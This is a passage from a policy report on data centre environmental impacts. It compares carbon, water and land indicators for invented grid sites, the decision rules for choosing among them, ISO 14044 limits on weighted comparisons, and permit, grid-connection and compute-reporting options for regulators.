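Reported and actual power supply also differ because annual accounts don't match generation with use hour by hour. A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If it buys solar certificates for that amount, its annual accounts balance, but other plants still have to supply roughly 440 gigawatt-hours because the sun is down for about half the hours in the year. Mereu warns that sites running on coal or gas at night could therefore earn a green label.

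EU officials changed the label's rules on certificates during drafting. The March draft limited certificates by time and place but did not apply those limits to power purchase agreements. Arthur Cox's *Data centres EU consults on regulation for rating sustainability*, a law firm's summary, suggests that officials exempted the agreements because they at least guarantee new wind or solar plants. By July, the basic certificate indicator had no time limit and accepted generation from any connected electricity market zone. A separate, stricter indicator covers certificates that match the hour of use and come from new plants.

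The separate indicator is an improvement because a buyer comparing two labels could tell whether each reflected a new wind farm or only purchased certificates. The current database also separates certificates, power purchase agreements and on-site generation, but the published averages merge them into one renewable share.

Annual totals don't show how much water a site uses in dry months. In a hypothetical basin, the scarcity factor is 20 for the three dry summer months and 1 for the rest of the year. One site uses 10 million litres every month, and another uses 40 million in each dry month and none in the other nine. Both report 120 million litres, but after scarcity weighting the steady site's total is 690 million litres and the summer site's is 2,400 million. Cooling with outside air tends to produce the summer pattern, as at Middenmeer, where water use depended on a few hot days. EU operators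 report how hot the year was at their location, but they give only a single annual figure for this, as they do for water.

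## How multi-indicator accounting would change siting decisions and compute rules

Multi-indicator accounting means reporting or deciding on several impacts side by side, in this case carbon, water and land. Even with full figures for every site, an operator or regulator would still have to choose between a site with low emissions and one with low water use. That choice depends on a decision rule, and different rules can select different sites from the same figures.

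### Four rules for choosing among four sites

Suppose an operator can build on any of four invented grids. A and B are the two from the accounting section. The factors that Attenni and colleagues publish give these results:

| Site | Electricity mix | Carbon (g/kWh) | Water (L/kWh) | Land (ha/TWh) | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% hydropower, 30% nuclear, 25% wind | 17 | 8.2 | 1,811 | 0.45 |
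| B | 60% gas, 20% coal, 20% nuclear | 460 | 1.4 | 894 | 0.37 |
| C | 65% nuclear, 15% wind, 10% hydropower, 10% gas | 61 | 3.1 | 1,095 | 0.17 |
| D | 50% wind, 50% gas | 251 | 0.55 | 3,610 | 0.51 |

The figures are averages for grid electricity only and exclude cooling water at the site. If gas plants served the added demand on all four grids, every site would cause about 490 grams and 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, and the choice of site would make no difference until someone built new power plants.

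The simplest rule uses one indicator. An operator who looks only at carbon chooses A, one who looks only at water chooses D, and one who looks only at land chooses B. This rule ignores the other impacts, however large they are. Choosing A over D cuts emissions by 93% but multiplies water consumption by 15. No single-indicator rule selects C, because it ranks second on carbon, second on land and third on water.

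A weighted score lets a good result on one indicator make up for a bad result on another. The last column of the table averages the three indicators on the job scheduler's 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. C has by far the best score. If water and land share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes C only when carbon's weight exceeds about 0.83. The GreenDirector scheduler uses a carbon weight of 0.71, which would still lead to C.

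With equal weights, a litre of water here counts as much as 58 grams of CO2 equivalent, compared with 4.8 grams for an average litre in the BIRDS framework. Site A emits 44 grams less than site C but consumes 5.2 litres more water. If land is left out, A is therefore the better site whenever a litre counts for less than about 8.5 grams. With the BIRDS figure, A is better where water scarcity is average, but C is better where water is more than about 1.8 times as scarce as average.

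Some planners derive the weights from the data. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) describes a way for grid planners to rank sites before developers apply, giving the most weight to the criteria on which the sites differ most. It now covers only power-system criteria, but planners could add others. A common version of this weighting, applied to the four sites, gives carbon 44%, water 40% and land 16%, and again ranks C first.

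Like the job scheduler's scales, weights of this kind depend on which sites are on the list, not on how much harm each impact does, so they are less neutral than they look. As a sensible safeguard, the framework compares the shortlist with one from fixed weights and one from equal weights. A site that stays near the top under all three is a safer choice than one whose rank depends on a particular set of weights.

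Suppose a regulator instead caps water consumption at 4 litres per kilowatt-hour, and the operator picks the lowest-carbon site that meets the cap. Site A exceeds it, so the operator chooses C. Under this rule, water use below the limit does not count, and no carbon saving can justify going above it.

The operator's choice therefore depends on the level of the cap. Any limit between 3.1 and 8.2 litres leads to C, but a limit of 3 litres rules out C as well. The operator then chooses D, which emits four times as much carbon.

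The regulator would also need to state how to count reservoir evaporation, because the method could decide whether an operator passes. With the corrections for Arizona's climate and Lake Powell's other uses, A consumes 4.2 litres and slightly exceeds the 4-litre limit. With Washington state's climate instead of Arizona's, it consumes 1.5 litres and wins.

Caps make the most sense where there is a physical limit, such as the amount of water a river basin can spare in August. Qu and colleagues use such limits for regional water and land in their global siting model. A single national cap per kilowatt-hour is harder to defend because it would treat A the same whether its dams were in a desert or a rainforest.

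The fourth rule rejects a site only if another available site is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. None of the four sites fails this test. A fifth site powered half by gas and half by coal would fail, because its 655 grams, 1.45 litres and 1,078 hectares are all worse than site B's figures.

This test needs no weights, so people who disagree about the value of water can still agree on the result. But it removes few sites, and fewer as the list of indicators grows. The result can also depend on the definition of an indicator. If land means only the ground that equipment covers, D takes about 270 hectares per terawatt-hour and B takes 447, so D does better than B on all three indicators and B drops out.

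In a similar test on their job-shifting simulations, Attenni and colleagues tried 66 sets of weights for the Azure regions and found none that minimised carbon, water and land together. In the Amazon simulation, a carbon-only rule that ignored the footprint of moving data did worse than other options on every indicator. A regulator could rule out choices like that one without deciding how to weigh carbon, water and land against each other.

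C's lead also depends on which impacts the table includes. It gets 65% of its electricity from nuclear power, and the life cycle assessments of graphics cards found much higher ionising radiation and phosphorus pollution on France's nuclear-heavy grid than on the US or Chinese grids. With radiation as a fourth indicator, C would probably have the worst figure for it. C might still rank first with equal weights, but by a smaller margin.

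### What ISO 14044 allows in public comparisons

ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 treat the weights given to different environmental impacts as value choices, and ISO 14044 suggests trying several sets of weights. *FDBNS 14044:2006* (2025), a draft from the Bahamas' standards body, BBSQ, reproduces the text of ISO 14044.

The rules are stricter for a study that supports a public claim that one product is environmentally better than or equal to a competing one. Such a study must not use weighting. It has to compare the products one indicator at a time, using a sufficiently comprehensive set of indicators, and test how sensitive the results are to data and assumptions. Even then, the impact results cannot be the only basis for claiming that one product is better overall.

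An operator following the standard could therefore publish the three columns of figures for sites A and C, with suitable tests, but could not use the equal-weight score to advertise C as the greener site. The standard also warns that putting each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1, which it calls normalisation, can change a study's conclusions.

The ban applies to life cycle studies that support public claims about products. It does not stop a government from using weights to award a contract or subsidy, which is a political choice. The standard's advice to keep the unweighted results available is still worth following there, because it lets losing bidders and residents see how the weights affected the result. ISO (2022) later issued a technical specification on weighting and single scores, ISO/TS 14074, but it recommends no particular method, for the same reason.

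### Permits, grid connections and public money

Governments already control several decisions in which they could use these rules.

**Permits.** Some water permits already work like caps. According to ITIF, a facility in Ohio's part of the Lake Erie watershed legally needs a consumptive-use permit to withdraw more than 1 million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day of new or additional water. It must show that it will cause no significant adverse impact.

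Wierman and Ren warn that a cap on a data centre's on-site water use can push the operator to dry cooling, which shifts some of the burden to the grid. ITIF proposes that water and electricity regulators review large projects together, so that one review would cover the effects on both systems. It also wants performance standards that leave the choice of technology to the operator.

**Grid connections.** Many grid operators connect customers in the order they apply, so environmental indicators don't affect the decision. In parts of West London, this queue delayed homes as well as businesses. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports that some housing developers learned in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

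Ireland has moved further, and its regulator now requires grid operators to consider whether a proposed data centre is in a congested part of the network. New data centres must also provide generation or storage equal to the maximum power they request, and develop additional renewable supply. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and their share could reach 31% by 2034.

These conditions could shift burdens too. A developer might meet the capacity condition with a gas plant, which adds carbon and uses some water, and the renewable condition with a wind farm, which takes land. A regulator that already asks for the capacity and renewable plans could also ask how much water and land the same plants would use, with little extra work.

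Grid connection rules can influence developers because a connection is often what they need most. According to Qu and colleagues, waits for a connection in Northern Virginia are now 5–7 years, although companies can build a very large data centre in one or two. A developer offered a quicker connection in return for a few more disclosures would probably accept. ITIF suggests using the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's powers over grid connections to enforce data transparency, though it found no sign that the commission considers water part of its job.

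Marciniak argues that public subsidies should come with an environmental assessment, realistic forecasts, a transparent comparison of costs and benefits, and rules on who pays for extra infrastructure. Google's property tax cut in The Dalles shows how much bargaining power a local government can have. The government could make such a tax cut conditional on a ceiling on peak-day water use, and recover some of the money if the company exceeded it.

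Governments usually score bids for cloud and AI services with weights already, so adding carbon, water and land to the score is easy in principle. But a cloud service may run in many places, so bidders have to name the regions where the work will run. A buyer that accepts a company-wide average instead would reward companies for sites that the contract doesn't use.

**Public land.** A government that leases its own land can compare sites before any developer has spent money on one. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Such an agency could publish carbon, water and land figures for all its candidate sites, reject any site that is worse than another on every indicator, and put water limits in the lease.

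In *What an AI Data Center Takes*, the executive director of the Green Software Foundation, an industry body, points out that by the time a data centre reports its impacts, the company has already fixed the location, cooling system and grid capacity. The article proposes an "AI Siting Ledger" of eight questions for developers to answer before they build. They cover the amount and source of the water, the cost of delivering the electricity, whether the computing can slow down when the grid is short of power, who uses the land now, what lies nearby, what public incentives are worth, who checks the promises and what happens when the facility closes.

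### Location data for large training runs

Compute governance means steering AI through rules on chips, data centres and large training runs. It usually aims at safety, but it also gives regulators a list of the biggest computing jobs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and developers of such models must already document energy consumption. If they also had to report where the training took place, officials could estimate its carbon, water and land use.

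The estimate that Aczel and colleagues give for OpenAI's GPT-4 shows why location matters. They put its training at 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours, 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 600 million litres of water and 0.9 square kilometres of land. Those footprints match 60 gigawatt-hours multiplied by the world average factors, so they would be the same wherever the training took place. On the four invented grids, the same electricity gives very different results:

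| Where 60 GWh is used | Carbon (tonnes) | Water (million litres) | Land (hectares for a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 494 | 109 |
| B | 27,600 | 85 | 54 |
| C | 3,700 | 185 | 66 |
| D | 15,000 | 33 | 217 |

Besides total energy, a useful report on a training run would need only the site or sites, each site's monthly electricity use, PUE, each site's water withdrawal and discharge, and the source of that water. Officials could then apply the same published factors to every developer. This would avoid a problem in the accounting studies, where differences between teams' factor tables can exceed differences between sites.

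Reports on training would still leave out most of the electricity AI uses. According to Aczel and colleagues, 80–90% of AI's energy goes to answering users' requests. That work can move between regions from hour to hour, and covering it would require reports from data centres as well as model developers.

Officials would also have to ask first for figures based on the physical grid, with any contracts listed separately, so that certificates could not improve the carbon figure without changing the water and land figures.

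### What the UN University and the Water Foundation propose

Aczel and colleagues want governments to include AI infrastructure in energy planning, carbon accounting, water governance and land-use permits. Developers would publish their energy use and footprints in standard units, with separate figures for training, deployment and individual tasks. Each report would give a location-based estimate and one using the world average, so readers could see how much the site's location affects the footprint.

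Their siting proposals are more specific, with guidelines and incentives to steer data centres away from water-scarce or carbon-intensive regions. Operators would screen projects for environmental impact and assess the combined effect of neighbouring projects, and communities would take part early. Public buyers would favour low-footprint services, and investors would treat electricity, carbon, water and land footprints as material risks. International bodies would agree on common methods and try to reduce incentives to shift burdens across borders.

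This amounts to rough caps on carbon and water stress, with land use left to permits. Whether site A passes would depend on where its reservoirs are. Aczel and colleagues do not say how scarce water must be before a region is off limits, or what to do when the only low-carbon region nearby is dry, and the choice of rule matters most in those cases.

The Water Foundation starts from the people near the site and makes five proposals:

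- Communities should have enough technical help to assess a project, and then be able to block it or negotiate enforceable benefits.
- Siting and design should match local water and energy conditions, with a preference for mild climates and places with recycled water.
- Companies should report projected and actual water use, consumption and peak demand.
- Developers should pay the full costs they impose on water systems.
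- Governments can use moratoriums to gain time for assessing impacts and writing protections.

The last proposal is already common. By early 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had introduced moratorium bills, and dozens of cities and counties had passed moratoriums. In the first quarter of 2026, local campaigns led developers to cancel 20 projects worth about $41 billion.

The two sets of proposals would work well together because each covers a gap in the other. The Water Foundation's list includes peak demand, which is easy to miss in annual footprints like those of Aczel and colleagues. But those footprints include the water and land used by power plants far from the town. The Water Foundation is also more willing to conclude that a facility should not exist, and it warns officials against treating its proposals as a checklist for a good data centre.

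### Objections and replies

Some people argue that climate change should come first, because warming affects the whole world and lasts for centuries, while a river can recover after a wet winter. They worry that adding water and land to the score will penalise hydropower and wind, and drive computing back to gas. The worry is reasonable, since an operator who minimised water alone would choose D, which emits more than 14 times as much carbon as A.

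A rule can give carbon priority and still account for other impacts. An operator who moves from B to C under the 4-litre cap still gets 90% of the carbon saving available at A. For a data centre that uses one terawatt-hour a year, choosing C over A adds about 44,000 tonnes of emissions and saves 5.2 billion litres of water. That water saving probably doesn't justify the extra emissions in a wet region, but it may in a basin that runs dry every summer. A carbon-only rule would favour A in both places.

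Better water data would also strengthen the case for putting carbon first. If reservoirs in both mixes lost only 2.1 litres per kilowatt-hour of hydropower, the figure for Washington's climate, A would use slightly less water than C. Carbon's weight would then only need to exceed about 0.51 for A to rank first.

ITIF argues that local regulators should oversee water use in the United States and that national mandates would be a mistake. States regulate water consumption, often under different legal traditions. In the West, earlier claims generally have priority, while in the East, landowners beside a river may make reasonable use of it. The water used per kilowatt-hour of electricity also varies by region. ITIF puts it at 2.1 gallons (7.9 litres) in the hydropower-rich Pacific Northwest and 0.13 gallons (0.5 litres) in solar-heavy California.

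That is a good argument against a national limit but a weak one against common measurement. The Green Software Foundation's article suggests standard questions and methods with local thresholds, which would let each state decide how much water use is too much. ITIF itself recommends standard disclosures for each facility and wants federal agencies to support them.

Local regulators also cannot control water use they don't know about. In the Michigan model, six of the eight subbasins with the largest rise in depletion had no data centre. If power plants across a state line supply the electricity, the regulator who approves the data centre has no authority over the basin that loses the water, so someone has to pass information about that water use between the states.

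Reporting costs money and can reveal confidential information. A small operator may have no staff to prepare environmental accounts, and a competitor could use a site's monthly electricity use to estimate how many chips it holds. Reporting also raises security concerns for sites that do government work.

Most of the reporting cost is avoidable because operators already have electricity and water bills, and officials can calculate indirect water and land use from the site's grid region. A minimum size would exempt the smallest operators, but setting it very high would also exempt midsize data centres, which together use a lot of water.

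Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Regulators could keep site data private and publish totals by river basin, perhaps a year late, but in a basin with only one data centre, the total would reveal that site's figure. Residents of such basins also have the most reason to want the figure. Google already publishes water consumption for each of its US sites, so at least one large company accepts disclosing it. Each site's electricity use is more sensitive, and a regulator could reasonably keep it confidential while publishing the water and carbon estimates in broad ranges.

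Voluntary reporting by companies has not produced comparable figures. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources* (2026), some companies report total water use while others report only cooling or partial data, and not all separate drinking water from recycled water. *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* finds the same lack of standard disclosure in the state with the most data centres. It recommends standard reports for each facility and planning for future demand.

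The strongest objection is that land data are too poor to use. Which site uses the least land depends on how land use is defined. Site B uses the least under Attenni's factors, but site C does if only covered ground counts. A hectare figure also leaves out the land's ecological value, a limitation that Attenni and colleagues acknowledge.

Poor data are a reason to give land a limited role. Of the four sites, C has the best equal-weight score whether land use is calculated with Attenni's factors, limited to covered ground, or left out. A regulator could report land use under both definitions without scoring either, and use maps to exclude protected areas, wetlands and good farmland. That would address most of the local harm without requiring a reliable estimate of hectares per kilowatt-hour. It would not address land used to generate electricity in another country, such as forest cut for wood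 pellets.

**Strict rules will send projects to weaker jurisdictions.** Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that a few very large buyers can influence how a power system develops and still choose among jurisdictions. That choice could be wide, since the siting model by Qu and colleagues keeps only 5% of computing close to users. A province that demands water data and a cap may lose the investment to one that demands neither.

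Losing a project can be the right outcome if a cap in a dry basin sends the data centre to a wet one with an equally clean grid. The move is harmful if the new location is just as dry or has a dirtier grid, and the impacts there go unreported. There is little evidence on how often either happens, and grid access and cheap power may influence companies far more than environmental rules do.

Rules that apply to the buyer or the AI developer are harder to avoid by building elsewhere than rules that apply to the data centre. A public buyer in Europe can ask for a server's water and carbon figures in any country, and the AI Act's documentation duties apply wherever a model's servers are. Local caps are still necessary because only they protect a particular river, but a developer would gain less by moving to avoid them if its customers and regulators could also see the new site's figures.
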